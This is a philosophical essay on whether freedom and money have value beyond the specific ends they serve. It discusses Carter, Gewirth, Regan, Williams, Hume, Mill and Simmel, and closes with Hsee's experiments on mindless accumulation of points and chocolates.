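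Kymlicka used Charles Taylor's comparison of London with communist Albania. Albania had abolished religion, but it also had very few traffic lights. A Londoner might have to stop at lights several times a day, and most people go to church far less often. If we counted only the acts that each government prevented, Albania might rank as the freer country. Most people would reply that worship matters more than driving straight through a junction. But then they are judging the two freedoms by what they are for, and Kymlicka's point is that the amount of freedom plays no part in that judgement.

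Carter conceded to Costella that if we weight each freedom by the value of what it allows, talk of overall freedom becomes redundant, because we could say everything we wanted to by discussing the specific freedoms. But he thinks Dworkin and Kymlicka went wrong by considering only measures of this kind. Matthew Kramer has proposed a compromise that multiplies the physical extent of the actions open to a person by evaluative weights. Carter rejects it because the weights still come from the value of being free to do particular things.

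The dispute affects how much freedom it makes sense to want. According to *Measuring freedom, and its value*, a 2021 London School of Economics thesis, more freedom is always better, other things being equal, if freedom is valuable in itself, but not if it is valuable only for the specific ends it lets us pursue. Similarly, if the saver values money only for what he might do with it, he could reach a point where another deposit adds nothing.

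Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, describes a difficulty for anyone who connects non-specific value with sheer amount. The variety of our options, rather than their number, seems to protect us against our mistakes. Suppose you are sure that the blue car is your best way to travel. You may be wrong, so an alternative is worth having as insurance, and a train is better insurance than a red car. Similarly, having five hundred identical cans of Coke to choose from is hardly better than having fifty.

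Garnett thinks he can answer this objection, and he goes on to defend a place for number in a neutral ranking of options. But he is writing about what a liberal state should do, and some of his reasons for neutrality apply only to states. For example, a state should not force people to submit for reasons they could reasonably reject. The saver isn't forcing anything on anyone, and he may use his own opinions about what is worth doing. Like the state, he might be mistaken, and for him the larger fridge is no better. The train is better insurance than the red car because it would be useful if he turned out to dislike driving or lost his licence. Variety seems to matter because of the different ends the options would serve.

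### Pellegrino's objection

Pellegrino argues that the value of the actions one is free to do fully explains why freedom matters. He starts with a case that seems to favour Carter. Vasilij and Rose are both happy and committed Communists in the 1970s, but Vasilij lives in Moscow, where he has no alternative, and Rose lives in New York, where she has many. Pellegrino assumes that none of Rose's other options is worth anything. Most people still think she has the better life, and her freedom seems to be the only thing that could make it better.

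Pellegrino then describes three other lives. Ludwig is a gifted pianist whose family put him in front of a piano before he could understand what it was, and he has never been able to imagine another life. Franz, the son of poor peasants, took up the violin late and by choice, and did very well. Wolfgang freely drifted from one bizarre enterprise to another until he ended up on welfare, having achieved nothing. Pellegrino says that if freedom has value whatever we do with it, we would have to rank Wolfgang level with Franz and above Ludwig, which few people would want to do. Wolfgang's freedom even seems to make his life worse, since he wasted it himself.

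Pellegrino generalises the objection using options of which only one, *c*, is worth anything. Counting options ranks {*a*, *b*} equal to {*c*, *d*}, and both above {*c*} alone. He calls this greedy because it counts the value of freedom and ignores the value of everything else.

This objection is unfair to Carter. He told Costella that freedom doesn't gain its value *only* from its content, which leaves room for specific value too. Suppose that *c* is worth 10 points, that *a*, *b* and *d* are worth nothing in themselves, and that every option adds a tenth of a point for freedom. Then {*c*, *d*} scores 10.2, {*c*} scores 10.1 and {*a*, *b*} scores 0.2, which is the order Pellegrino wants. Franz can also come out well ahead of Wolfgang.

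Pellegrino's next objection is harder to avoid. If every extra option adds a little value, enough worthless options will be better than a small set containing something good. With the same numbers, it takes 102 worthless options to beat {*c*}. He calls this the liberal repugnant conclusion, after Derek Parfit's argument that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of very happy people. Carter's best defence is that extra freedom adds value only up to a point of satiation, a possibility he allows for. If freedom could never contribute more than 5 points, no number of worthless options would beat {*c*}.

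But Pellegrino also tells us in advance which options are worthless, and the argument from ignorance is about people who don't know this. If the saver knew that he would never want a motorbike, he would have no reason to save for the chance of buying one. So the objection does not refute the argument from ignorance. Carter still has a problem, though, because the instrumental value seems to disappear once people know which options are worthless to them.

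Pellegrino himself thinks freedom is an enabler, which lets other things contribute their value but adds none of its own. He compares it to the silly jokes friends tell each other, which may be worthless in themselves, or even offensive if told to a stranger, but bring out what is good in the friendship. This explains why Rose's life is better than Vasilij's, since her commitment to Communism is worth more because she could have chosen otherwise. But it does not explain what money is good for, because if the saver buys a piano, it will sound no better than if his uncle had given it to him. His money is an ordinary means of getting the piano.

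### Whether ignorance reveals a distinct kind of value

Suppose a woman inherits a ring of twenty keys and a locked desk with £1,000 inside. Only one key opens the desk, and she doesn't know which, so she keeps them all. She would be foolish to sell any one of them for less than £50. Then a locksmith tells her which key fits. That key is now worth £1,000 to her and the other nineteen are worth nothing. The ring as a whole is worth the same as before. She has learned which key its value came from, but having many keys never added to that value.

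If the saver is like her, the argument from ignorance does not establish a distinct kind of value. Hayek came close to admitting this about liberty when he wrote that there would be little case for it if people were omniscient and knew their future wants as well as everything that affects their present ones.

Carter could reply that the desk already has its lock, whereas a person's future may not be settled. When Kate was a teenager, there may not yet have been a fact about whether she would become a surgeon. If so, it would be wrong to say that one of her skills was already the useful one and she just didn't know which. That difference is real, but we would still explain what each skill was worth to her by how much it would help in each career she might choose and how likely she was to choose that career.

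We can do the same for money. Suppose that a woman will come to have exactly one of a number of possible ends. If *p* is the probability that she will have a particular end, and *v* is what the money would be worth to her if she did, then what it is worth to her now is the sum of *p* × *v* over all the ends:

Σ *pᵢvᵢ*

If a person is equally likely to have any one of a hundred ends, and money would be worth £500 to her whichever it was, the expected value of the money is £500. If she learns that money would be useless for one of the ends, the expected value falls to £495. If it would be useless for all of them, the expected value is zero.

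So the value of her money depends entirely on the ends taken together, though hardly on any particular one. Defining non-specific instrumental value as independent of any specific end makes this easy to miss. The money would still be worth having if any one end were removed, but it doesn't follow that it would be worth having if all of them were.

People can have some idea of the total without drawing up such a list. This is important because someone who started saving in 1960 could not have listed a home computer, and unforeseen uses like that matter most to Hayek's argument. A car insurer can't say in January which customers will crash, or how, but it knows roughly what the year's claims will cost because it has seen other years. The cost will still consist entirely of particular crashes. Similarly, a person who has often needed money for things she didn't foresee has good evidence that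 she will need it for such things again.

Dworkin and Kymlicka therefore seem to be right about where the instrumental value of freedom comes from, and the same goes for money. But this doesn't mean people should value only specific freedoms, or save only for specific purchases. The woman with the keys has to look after the whole ring, even though the value is all in one key, and she would lose something if she insisted on having a particular key in mind. Economists call a related attitude a preference for flexibility. People with this preference rank a set of options at least as high as any smaller set it contains, because they don't know what their later tastes will be. John Rawls's primary goods, which a rational person is presumed to want whatever else he or she wants, are another attempt to say what is worth having before we know a person's specific ends.

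The argument from ignorance does support a distinct way of *valuing* a means. The saver can reasonably value his money for the sake of whatever he will want, even though all its value as a means comes from particular things he can't yet name. He only needs to think it likely enough that there will be such things, and to care now about getting them.

Suppose a man has saved for thirty years, and his doctor tells him he will die tonight. He has nobody to leave his money to and no cause he wants to support. His savings are now worth almost nothing to him, even though he has as many possible ends as before. It is still possible, for example, that he will recover and take up sailing. Merely possible ends are not enough to make the money valuable to him, because almost none of them is likely.

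## The view that any agent must value freedom and power

Kant's claim that a rational being must will the means to possible purposes had little to support it, because almost anything has possible purposes. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth started instead from the purposes people actually have. Everyone who acts has at least one. He argued that anyone with a purpose must value certain all-purpose means and contradicts herself if she claims not to care about them.

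This view would help the saver, who cannot tell his friend what the money is for. If every purpose requires the same means, the friend doesn't need to know the purpose.

### From acting to needing freedom

In a reply to one of his critics, Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, gives a short version of the argument. The part that concerns means goes roughly like this, in the words of the person acting:

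1. I do X for the sake of a purpose E.
2. E is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being in order to act for E, or for any other purpose.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, and I must have them.

Gewirth uses "good" loosely, for whatever an agent values by his own standards, moral or not. A burglar thinks it good to get into the house he has chosen. The "must" in the last line is stronger than a detached remark about means and ends. A neighbour can observe that the burglar must have a crowbar without caring whether he gets one, but Gewirth thinks the burglar cannot be so detached about his own freedom.

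The argument is in the first person throughout. Gewirth was not trying to prove that freedom is good, only that anyone who acts has to think so. It is therefore no objection that the burglar's purposes are bad ones. (Gewirth goes on to argue that the agent must claim a right to these goods and grant everyone else the same right.)

### The generic conditions of agency

Gewirth's defenders use the term "generic conditions of agency" for the things an agent needs whatever her purposes. Deryck Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, lists life, health, food, clothing, shelter, freedom of action, accurate information, and enough mental balance to turn wishes into behaviour. He counts something as a generic condition if going without it would, immediately or over time, have some bad effect on a person's ability to act or to succeed, whatever she was trying to do.

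Gewirth sorted these conditions into three levels:

- **Basic** conditions make action possible at all. Life and freedom from coercion are examples.
- **Non-subtractive** conditions keep a person's general capacity for success from falling. Accurate information about her purposes is one.
- **Additive** conditions raise that capacity, as new knowledge does.

Gewirth used "freedom" to mean the ability to control one's behaviour by one's own unforced and informed choice. Psychological obstacles such as compulsions can damage this ability, as can external ones such as laws or locked doors.

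Much of what Beyleveld lists is what Hobbes called power. The list does not mention money, but money would pass Beyleveld's test for anyone who has to buy food. The saver's pension already covers his food, so his extra deposits would have to count as additive, which they would only if they improved his chances of success whatever he wanted to do.

### Purposes the agent does not have

Donald Regan argues in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods* (1999) that even if the list is right, step 4 establishes much less than Gewirth thought. The objection had occurred to others, including E. J. Bond and Jan Narveson in 1980, but Regan develops it most fully.

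His main example is Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal commands. Zeke has to value being free to worship Baal. He thinks worshipping the rival god Marduk is an abomination, and his purpose gives him no use for the freedom to do it. So having a purpose commits him to valuing the freedoms that purpose requires, and no others. The same is true of people with more ordinary purposes. The customer saving for a boat needs to be free to sail it, but she may have no use for the freedom to keep bees.

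Gewirth's premises therefore support only the particular reading, but the saver needs the general one because he values his money for whichever ends he turns out to have.

Regan also doubts that every agent must value being alive, which is the most basic condition on the list. Joan wants to be dead. She will have to do something to bring this about, and she can do it only while she is alive. But she doesn't value being alive even as a means, because if she were not alive she would already have what she wants. (It would be different if she wanted to kill herself, rather than just to be dead.)

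The step from 3 to 4 is a problem because a person may need something in order to *act* for a purpose without needing it for the purpose to be *achieved*. If a man's shed is on fire, he needs to be able to reach the hose to put the fire out himself, but if rain puts it out first, he has lost nothing by being unable to reach the hose.

Zeke might even be willing to give up his power of choice. If Baal cares only that certain bodies make certain movements, Zeke could let the high priests move his limbs with electrodes in his brain. He might prefer this, since he is weak-willed and the priests never lapse in attention.

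### The dispositional answer

Gewirth answers that an agent values her freedom in what he called "generic-dispositional" form, as a general ability rather than a collection of separate permissions. On this view, Zeke uses the same ability to choose Baal that he would use to choose Marduk. If he values that ability, he values something that would serve either god.

This works only if the same ability can serve different ends. Many of the body's powers can. The legs that carry Zeke to Baal's temple would also carry him to Marduk's, and his eyesight and memory would be as useful in serving one god as the other.

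Regan denies that the power of choice is like this. Gewirth described a free action as coming from a person's organised system of dispositions. Zeke's system includes his devotion to Baal, which would not help a worshipper of Marduk. We could say instead that Zeke is able to worship whichever god he is disposed to worship, if nothing stops him. But Regan thinks this is close to a logical truth, so it doesn't describe a capacity that anyone could value.

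That seems too quick, because people often fail to do what they think best even when nothing outside them prevents it. The self-control that gets Zeke out of bed for a ritual at dawn is a real ability that some people lack, and it would be equally useful for serving any god whose worship required getting up early.

The dispositional answer is much weaker when applied to external freedom. A government can permit the worship of Baal and forbid that of Marduk, and many governments have had laws of this kind. Zeke can want the permission without wanting the ban lifted. Gewirth's answer assumes what it should prove here, because it insists that Zeke really wants religious freedom in general, which his purpose does not require.

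Even if the ability is a single thing, Zeke can value it without valuing it for its many uses. If an accident left him able to walk only to Baal's temple and to wherever he gets his food, he would have lost nothing he cared about. Regan allows in a note that Zeke might value an ability under one description and not another, much as Ralph had different beliefs about Ortcutt under different descriptions. He sets the point aside because Gewirth's argument about rights only requires Zeke to claim the ability, and anyone who has it can use it for either god. But the point matters if we want to know what Zeke values the ability for.

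The difference between valuing something as an all-purpose means and valuing it as a means to a specific end also matters for money. Suppose a boatyard offers to exchange a customer's savings for a voucher worth slightly more, which she can spend only on a boat. If she is sure she wants a boat, she should accept, but someone saving for no particular purpose would be foolish to do so. Both have money, which is an all-purpose means, but the customer values hers as a means of buying a boat. Nothing in Gewirth's argument shows that she is making a mistake.

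### "Whatever my purposes are"

Regan suspects that the conclusion looks easier to reach than it is because the word "whatever" can go in two places. Writing A for the agent, we can put the two claims like this:

- ∀E (E is a purpose of A → A regards E as good).
- A holds that ∀E (E is or becomes a purpose of A → E is good).

With ∀E at the front, the claim is that A thinks each thing she is pursuing is good. This may well be true of everyone who acts. With ∀E after "A holds that", the claim is that A thinks anything she took up would be good, which is a strange opinion and not one that acting commits her to. Zeke admits that if he worshipped Marduk, he would think it good and would want the freedom to do it, but he adds that he would be wrong. His position is consistent, just as someone can want a particular sloop without wanting whatever sloop they might come to like.

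Gewirth had other reasons for thinking that an agent's concern extends beyond her present purposes. She is a prospective agent as well as a present one, he pointed out, and he quoted Hobbes's remark about assuring the way of one's future desire. Regan agrees that an agent must care about what she will be able to do next month, since most purposes take time. But this shows only that she will need those abilities for purposes she has now.

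He gives the example of a woman whose only aim in life is to stop the Three Gorges Dam in China. She can't tell which abilities will help, so she wants many. Her ignorance is about means, as in Hayek's argument for liberty, and it could lead her to want a lot of money and influence. But she would have no use for the power to promote the dam, and she doesn't want any of her resources for the sake of ends she doesn't hold.

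Gewirth also argued that a person's general abilities, more than her particular purposes, make up her well-being as an agent. His example was smoking, which a person may choose even though it damages her ability to do other things. Regan replies that training to be a great dancer also prevents someone from developing many other capacities, perhaps more of them than smoking does. If general abilities came first, the dancer would have a reason to give up dancing. But all-purpose means are there to be used for particular ends, as she has used hers, and most people would think that she had made good use of her youth.

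### People who expect to change

Regan grants that most people, unlike the fanatic Zeke, expect their purposes to change and want to be able to pursue the new ones. But even they do not want the freedom to pursue just any purpose. Zelda, who worships Baal as Zeke does, can imagine converting to Marduk one day and wants to be free to do so. She thinks that only a lunatic could worship Dagon, and she has no wish to protect her freedom to worship him.

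Someone could object that Zelda is fallible. She can agree, and reply that if she ever took up Dagon, it would more likely be through a mistake than a discovery.

Regan concludes that we can rescue Gewirth's argument only by assuming an agent who wants to be free to pursue her future projects, whatever they turn out to be. The saver is roughly such a person, so the conclusion holds for him. But it holds because he happens to care about that freedom, and Zeke could lack that concern without contradicting himself.

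Limits like Zelda's are less of a problem for money than for rights. She can decline to claim a right to worship Dagon, but she cannot easily own money that can't be spent on that worship. She could put her savings in a trust that would pay nothing to Dagon's priests, but this would hardly be worth the legal fees unless she thought the conversion fairly likely.

### What Williams grants

The English philosopher Bernard Williams examines a similar argument in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) and accepts more of it than Regan does. He asks whether there is anything that rational agents necessarily want, or would want if they thought hard enough, simply because they are agents.

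When people are about to act, they want some outcome, and they usually want to produce it themselves because they know that wishing for it will not be enough. An exception is a man who wants a woman to fall in love with him in a way that would not count if he directly brought it about. But people ordinarily want the outcome to come about because they wanted it and acted on that want, and they do not want anyone to get in the way. Williams says that, on reflection, we can see that we have "a general, dispositional, want not to be frustrated", especially by other people. He calls this a want for freedom.

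He then adds that we also want what he vaguely calls an adequate range of wants, since a person might be able to do everything she wants only because she wants very little.

Williams denies that we want limitless freedom. He argues that choosing and planning make sense only in a world where some things are out of reach, and that such limits are part of being a particular person with a life to lead. He remarks that Hobbes may have thought otherwise. But it is hard to separate Hobbes's view of what wanting anything involves from his grim view of what people must do to keep anything without a sovereign. On Williams's account, then, an agent could reasonably decide that she had enough power.

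It is less clear how much the general want for freedom amounts to. Someone who gets thirsty when she runs has a disposition to want water, but she may not want any now. If the want for freedom is like that, anyone who takes up a new purpose, including Zeke, will want not to be frustrated in it. But this disposition would not make him want freedom today for purposes he might have in ten years. Perhaps Williams meant a standing want that people already have. Many people do seem to have one, but Zeke could reflect very carefully and not find it in himself.

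The desire for an adequate range of wants does go beyond a person's present purposes, as the teenage Kate's similar wish for goals to pursue does. But Williams defends it only by observing that our wants might be impoverished, and Zeke would not agree that his were.

Williams also rejects step 2 of Gewirth's argument, because he thinks someone can want and pursue a thing without thinking it good. Calling it good means taking a point of view that other people could share, and even "good for me" refers to a person's longer-term interests, not just to what she wants now. He allows that my freedom is one of my fundamental interests, so perhaps I must regard it as good for me, but it doesn't follow that my freedom is good, period. The argument about means can still hold if Williams is right, since the saver can value his money as a means if he wants what it may bring him, whether or not he thinks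 those things would be good to have.

### Where Williams stops the argument

In Williams's account, the agent reasons that she needs freedom because she could not pursue her purposes, or any others, without it. She then prescribes that other people not interfere with her freedom.

Williams accepts that the agent needs freedom, and says that the claims about the basic conditions of rational action seem to be correct. He does not accept the prescription, the step where the agent first asserts a supposed right. A. W. Moore, in his commentary on the book, places the disagreement at the same step. He says Williams sees some hope for the claim that a rational agent must value her own freedom, but that valuing her own freedom is not the same as valuing anyone else's.

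Most of Williams's objections to the prescription bear only on rights. Another person can see that my demand to be left alone is reasonable without having any reason to leave me alone. I also don't have to make a rule about it. If I refuse to say that others may not interfere, I have not given them permission, because silence can count as permission only where there is a law. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that every agent must value freedom as a means.

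Williams points out that, without rules, whether other people can interfere with an agent depends on what she can do to stop them. This gives her another reason to want power. If she claims no right to her house, for example, she will want a good lock and friends nearby who can help her protect it.

One of his remarks does bear on means. He asks why, if I am going to prescribe anything, I should not prescribe that nobody interfere with my *particular* purposes. I want those to succeed as much as I want anything, and my need for basic freedom "was itself derived from that kind of want". He uses this against the claim to a right. But if the need for freedom comes from particular wants, then I need freedom only insofar as it serves them. Regan makes this objection to Gewirth.

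A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books found this chapter convincing, but complained that Williams assumes that a person's reasons depend on her existing motivations (he called such reasons internal). Someone who rejects this assumption could say that Zeke has a reason to protect his freedom to change his religion, whatever he wants now. But Gewirth's argument requires the reason to come from Zeke's own purposes, and this one would not.

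### The reply that this was not Gewirth's argument

Williams says in a note that his version is similar to Gewirth's "in several respects", and that he thinks Gewirth's fails for the same general reasons. Beyleveld agrees that the objections are sound against the argument Williams built, but denies that this argument was Gewirth's. He sets out what he takes to be Gewirth's actual argument in *Williams’ False Dilemma*, drawing on a 1991 reconstruction that Gewirth had endorsed.

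Williams starts from what an agent necessarily wants, while Beyleveld starts from what an agent must accept to understand that she is one. An agent who does X to achieve E must accept that, if she needs Y for E, she ought to get Y or give up E. If Y is a generic condition, she will need it whatever E is. She must therefore accept that she ought to defend having Y "for my purposes, whatever they might be", unless she is willing to suffer general damage to her ability to act.

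This has some advantages. A man who drinks too much may not seem to want his health, but he can still be making a mistake by his own standards if he needs it for things he does want. The exception at the end also covers Joan, who is willing to stop being an agent, and Zeke with his electrodes.

But "whatever they might be" is ambiguous in the way Regan described. If every purpose requires the generic conditions, an agent ought to have them whatever her purposes are, but it doesn't follow that she ought to have them *for the sake of* purposes she lacks.

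Beyleveld could reply that this doesn't matter, because anyone with a single purpose already needs everything on the list. That would be true if each item were necessary for every purpose. But his test is only whether going without the thing would have some bad effect, while the principle about E and Y applies to things the agent *needs*. New knowledge is on the list, but if Zeke already knows all the rituals, he can worship Baal without it.

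The rest of the dispute between Beyleveld and Williams is about rights, as is Gewirth's reply to the philosopher Martin Golding. Golding had objected, much as Williams did, that an amoralist can decline to talk about rights. Gewirth answers that an amoralist whose life is in danger must at least think that he ought to do what will save it. He must then think that he ought to be free to do it, and so that other people ought not to stop him. Even if the amoralist refuses to say what other people ought to do, he still has a use for his freedom.

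The saver similarly needs his health and liberty, since he can hardly go for a walk without them. But he could have taken all his walks and holidays without making any deposits. To justify the deposits, he needs either a present purpose that requires the money or a reason to care now about purposes he does not have yet.

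## The view that money and power come to be valued for themselves

After the saver has made deposits for thirty years, his friend may suspect that he simply likes having money. If so, having money is one of his final ends, and asking what the money is for would be like asking a music lover what music is for. The puzzle about him would disappear, because he would not value money as a means, or not only as a means.

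Aristotle thought wealth was merely useful, though he knew that poor men equate it with happiness. Hume, Mill and Simmel all tried to explain how people could come to want a useful thing for itself, rather than for what it can get them. However, the best-known miser among their examples does not want money for itself.

### Hume's miser

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of property and riches*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), describes a miser who delights in his riches though he has had them for forty years without ever using them. Hume finds this odd because he takes the essence of riches to be the power of procuring the pleasures and conveniences of life. On his account, metal coins are riches because they give this power, not because of their weight or hardness, and paper will do as well if people can get money for it.

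Hume thinks that, strictly speaking, a power is nothing apart from its exercise. A person has the power to do something only if he will probably, or at least possibly, do it, and we judge this from experience. If an enemy wearing a sword passes me in the street when I am unarmed, I don't think I am in his power, because I know that fear of the magistrate restrains him as well as a chain would. By the same reasoning, a man who has had money for forty years without buying any pleasures can't conclude that he is any nearer to them than if he had no money.

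But the miser imagines that he is nearer to the pleasures money can buy. Nothing outside him prevents him from spending, so he feels he could at any time. His will "casts a shadow or image of itself" even on the side it did not choose. He anticipates the pleasures as if they were certain, and the anticipation is itself a considerable pleasure. Hume, in *Of our esteem for the rich and powerful*, adds that such a man is very unlikely to use his money, and that his power seems "perfect and entire" only to himself.

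So this miser, unlike Langton's, values money for the sake of the pleasures it could buy, not as a final end. He has no particular pleasure in mind, and he is mistaken about how likely he is to have any, since he feels as if his chances of using the money were close to one when they are close to zero.

Leaving money unspent for a long time doesn't prove that the saver is making the same mistake as Hume's miser. A householder may own a fire extinguisher for forty years without using it, and if there has never been a fire, he is under no illusion about it. Hume's miser is different because he could have bought the pleasures at any time.

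This is awkward for the saver, who went without holidays and a better car even though he wanted them. He says he would spend the money next week if he found something worth buying, but his friend could reasonably ask why a holiday he wanted did not count. He may have a good answer, perhaps that he expects to want something later that will matter to him much more than a holiday. But he then has to think this fairly likely, and his last thirty years are part of the evidence about whether it is.

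### Mill on money as a part of happiness

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), held that some people want money for itself. He wrote that there is originally nothing more desirable about money than about "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that its worth is solely that of the things it will buy. But people satisfy so many of their desires with money that they come to associate it with all of them, which makes them desire it directly. Money then becomes part of what they think happiness is, as well as a means to it.

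Mill says the same of power and fame. He grants that both, unlike money, give some immediate pleasure, but he thinks their strongest natural attraction is the immense help they give us in getting other things.

His evidence is that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing as the desires that money could satisfy weaken. If someone wanted money only for what it buys, we would expect him to want less of it as he found less to buy. The evidence is good if we can rule out new uses for the money. An old man who has lost interest in travel and clothes may have become more worried about illness and the cost of a nurse, and he would then want more money for what it buys.

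Mill used money to defend his view that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He thought that people can desire virtue for its own sake, as part of their happiness, and he offered money as a parallel. In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore replied that what Mill admits about money is in "naked and glaring contradiction" with his argument that people desire only pleasure. Moore seems to be right, since a bank balance may give its owner pleasure but is not part of that pleasure. The mistake does not affect what Mill says about the love of money, though, because we can accept that some people want money for itself without believing that everything they want is part of happiness.

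On this account, the love of money need not involve an illusion. Mill compares it to the love of music, and says life would be a poor thing if we could not come to enjoy things that were originally indifferent to us. He would object to the love of money only where it did more harm than good to people's happiness in general. So if the saver has come to love money, he may be rational, but we were wrong to say he values it only as a means.

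Associations take time to form, so they can't fully explain why people want money before they know what to do with it. Suppose a man who had never seen money came to a large market and was told that a certain token would buy anything there. He would probably want a few tokens before he had looked round the stalls, because he would understand what they do, even though he had no pleasant associations with them. Mill's account is more convincing as an explanation of how such a desire changes over decades.

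Later in the chapter, Mill adds that people who began to do something from a motive often carry on from habit, and then "we often desire it only because we will it". Perhaps the saver set up a standing order when he was twenty-five and has never thought about it since. He may then neither love money nor be keeping it for later use.

### Simmel on the most complete means

Simmel tried to explain why money in particular should become an end for so many people. In the third chapter of *The Philosophy of Money*, he starts from the idea of a tool. We use up an ordinary means in achieving our purpose, but a tool survives the job and may have other uses that nobody foresaw. A dynasty may raise an army to fight abroad, for example, and later use it against opponents at home. The more uses a tool has, the less it is tied to any one of them. Money is the extreme case, because it has no purpose of its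 own and can serve almost any purpose its owner has. A worker can rarely transfer his skill from one trade to another, but an owner of capital can nearly always move his capital, at worst with some loss.

Simmel concludes that a sum of money is worth more than any one thing it will buy, because its owner is free to choose something else. Money also lets its owner choose when to buy. A man who trades his summer catch of fish for furs gives up something that will spoil by tomorrow for something he can't use until winter, whereas money is equally useful in both seasons.

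The advantage is greater for people who have more than they need. A poor man has to spend nearly everything on food and rent, so he has little choice about how to use his income. The saver's pension covers his needs, and he can do what he likes with the rest.

Money can't always be worth more than what it buys, or nobody would have a reason to buy anything. A customer who is sure she wants a boat loses nothing she cares about by giving up her other choices. The freedom to choose is valuable only to someone who may still want something else. So this part of Simmel's analysis supports the saver. Someone who doesn't know what he will want has a reason to prefer money to any particular thing at the same price, even if he doesn't value money for itself.

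Simmel explains how money becomes an end by pointing to the limits of attention. A person who has to take many steps to reach a goal can't keep them all in mind, and he will usually do best "to treat the means as if it were the end itself". He may forget the goal for long periods while still working towards it. In a modern economy these series of steps are very long, and getting money is an early step in most of them, so people spend much of their lives thinking about money and not about what comes after it. Simmel thought most people end up treating money as an absolute purpose.

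Because money has no purpose of its own, it is useful to people who have not yet decided on their goals. It is also a means to so many different goals that people can lose sight of the goals themselves. Money would be just as useful to the undecided if nobody ever made that mistake.

A person can also forget about an end and still have it. A climber may think only about the next handhold for an hour, but he will come down if someone shouts up that he is on the wrong mountain. Simmel's point about attention explains why the saver has no answer ready when his friend asks what the money is for, but it doesn't show that the saver wants the money for itself.

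Simmel does describe people who have gone further. His miser has given up all idea of spending, unlike Hume's, who enjoys imagining the dinners his money could buy. Simmel's miser loves his money as we might love someone we admire so much that their existence is enough to make us happy. He is like a collector who locks up his treasures and guards them jealously but does not enjoy them himself. Simmel says that money, like power, is a "mere potentiality", and that the miser wants to own this potentiality.

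### Telling the attitudes apart

The saver would lose interest in his banknotes if the government cancelled them and he could not exchange them. This shows that he doesn't love the notes themselves, but it doesn't show whether he loves being rich for its own sake, because a man who did would also lose interest in notes that no longer made him rich. To find out whether someone values spending power for itself, we have to leave him with the power and take away any prospect of using it.

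Suppose a man with no heirs and no cause to support learns that he will die tonight. He could still buy almost anything this evening, but then he hears that his bank has failed. He would hardly care if he wanted the money only for what it might bring him, but if he had come to want it for itself, the news would spoil his last evening, because he had hoped to die rich.

Simmel suggests another test when he says that a thing valued only as a means loses its value once we find a better and easier means to the same end. Suppose a foundation were legally bound to pay for anything the saver ever wants. Once he trusted the foundation, he would have no reason to keep making deposits for the sake of later purchases. If he continued, it might be because he loves money, but it might also be because he dislikes having to ask the foundation for it.

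Offering to sell him something nice is a less revealing test. He may refuse because he would rather keep his choices open, which can be sensible even if the thing is worth its price. A single refusal is therefore very weak evidence that he values money for itself. Forty years of refusals would be stronger evidence if he had far more money than he could need in an emergency.

Someone who saves from habit has never considered how much money he could use, so asking him should easily put him off saving. A lover of money can answer that he doesn't save money in order to use it.

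Many people probably value money and power both as means and for themselves. Mill himself says that something can be part of our end as well as a means to it. In those cases we can still ask how much people would want the thing if it were no longer useful.

### Points and ice cream

In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues define a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for effort. It has no value in itself, but they can trade it for something they want. In their experiments, people sometimes chose differently when there was a medium than when there was not.

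AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarises one of these, in which students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream or for seven minutes to get pistachio. When there were no points involved, about three quarters chose the shorter task. If the shorter task instead earns sixty points and the longer one a hundred, and the points can be exchanged only for the same two ice creams, the students face the same choice as before, but the longer task looks better because it earns more points.

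Hsee and his colleagues call this an illusion of advantage and describe two other illusions. A medium can make an uncertain reward seem certain, as when a worker is sure to get the points but needs luck to get the prize. It can also hide diminishing returns. The tenth hour of work may earn as many points as the first but add much less to the final reward.

These results show that people can care about points more than the prizes justify, but not that anyone wants points as a final end, because the points could buy something in every case. An illusion of advantage is a mistake about how good a means is, so it is closer to the error of Hume's miser than to Mill's love of money. To test for a final end, the experimenters would have had to see whether people still worked for points that led to nothing they wanted.

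### Chocolates that nobody could take home

Ten years later, Hsee and three colleagues came closer to doing this. Bownds (2013), in *Overearning*, quotes their description of the procedure, which had two five-minute phases. In the first, participants sat at a computer and either listened to music or pressed a key to hear a noise instead. A set number of noises earned one chocolate. In the second, participants could eat their chocolates but not earn more, and they had to leave behind any they didn't eat. They knew all this in advance, and the experimenters told them that their only objective was to make themselves as happy as possible.

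Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that "high earners" got a chocolate for every 20 times they heard a noise like wood being sawed. They earned 10.7 chocolates on average but ate only 4.3. "Low earners" needed 120 noises for each chocolate and earned 2.5. According to HuffPost, the high earners had predicted they could eat 3.75.

On average, the high earners ate only about half a chocolate more than they had predicted. They left more than six on the table, after listening to about 130 unpleasant noises to earn them. They might have wanted a few spares in case they turned out to be hungrier than they expected, but that seems unlikely to explain so many leftovers.

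Hsee and his colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. They found that people worked about the same amount whatever the rate of pay. This seems only roughly true, since the averages imply that high earners listened to about 215 noises and low earners to about 300. But high earners would have listened to only about 85 if they had stopped when they had enough to eat.

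A second experiment counts against the idea that the participants had come to want chocolates for their own sake. In this one, participants earned jokes, and the computer showed them all the jokes they had earned within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many did not have time to read them. The best number to earn was about 6.6. Chicago Booth Review reports that participants earned 11.3 jokes on average, but those first asked to think about how many they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier. The question would have given a person who loved having jokes no reason to earn fewer, but it might well have made someone who was pressing a key from habit stop and think.

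The third experiment also fits habit better. Every ten noises earned a chocolate. According to Big Think, a message at twelve chocolates told half of the participants that they could not earn any more. Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working* reports that, on average, people without the cap earned about 15 chocolates, people with it earned about 9, and both groups ate 7. The people with the cap were happier. If they had wanted chocolates for their own sake, we would expect the cap to have annoyed them. Since their average was below twelve, some of them must also have stopped before the cap.

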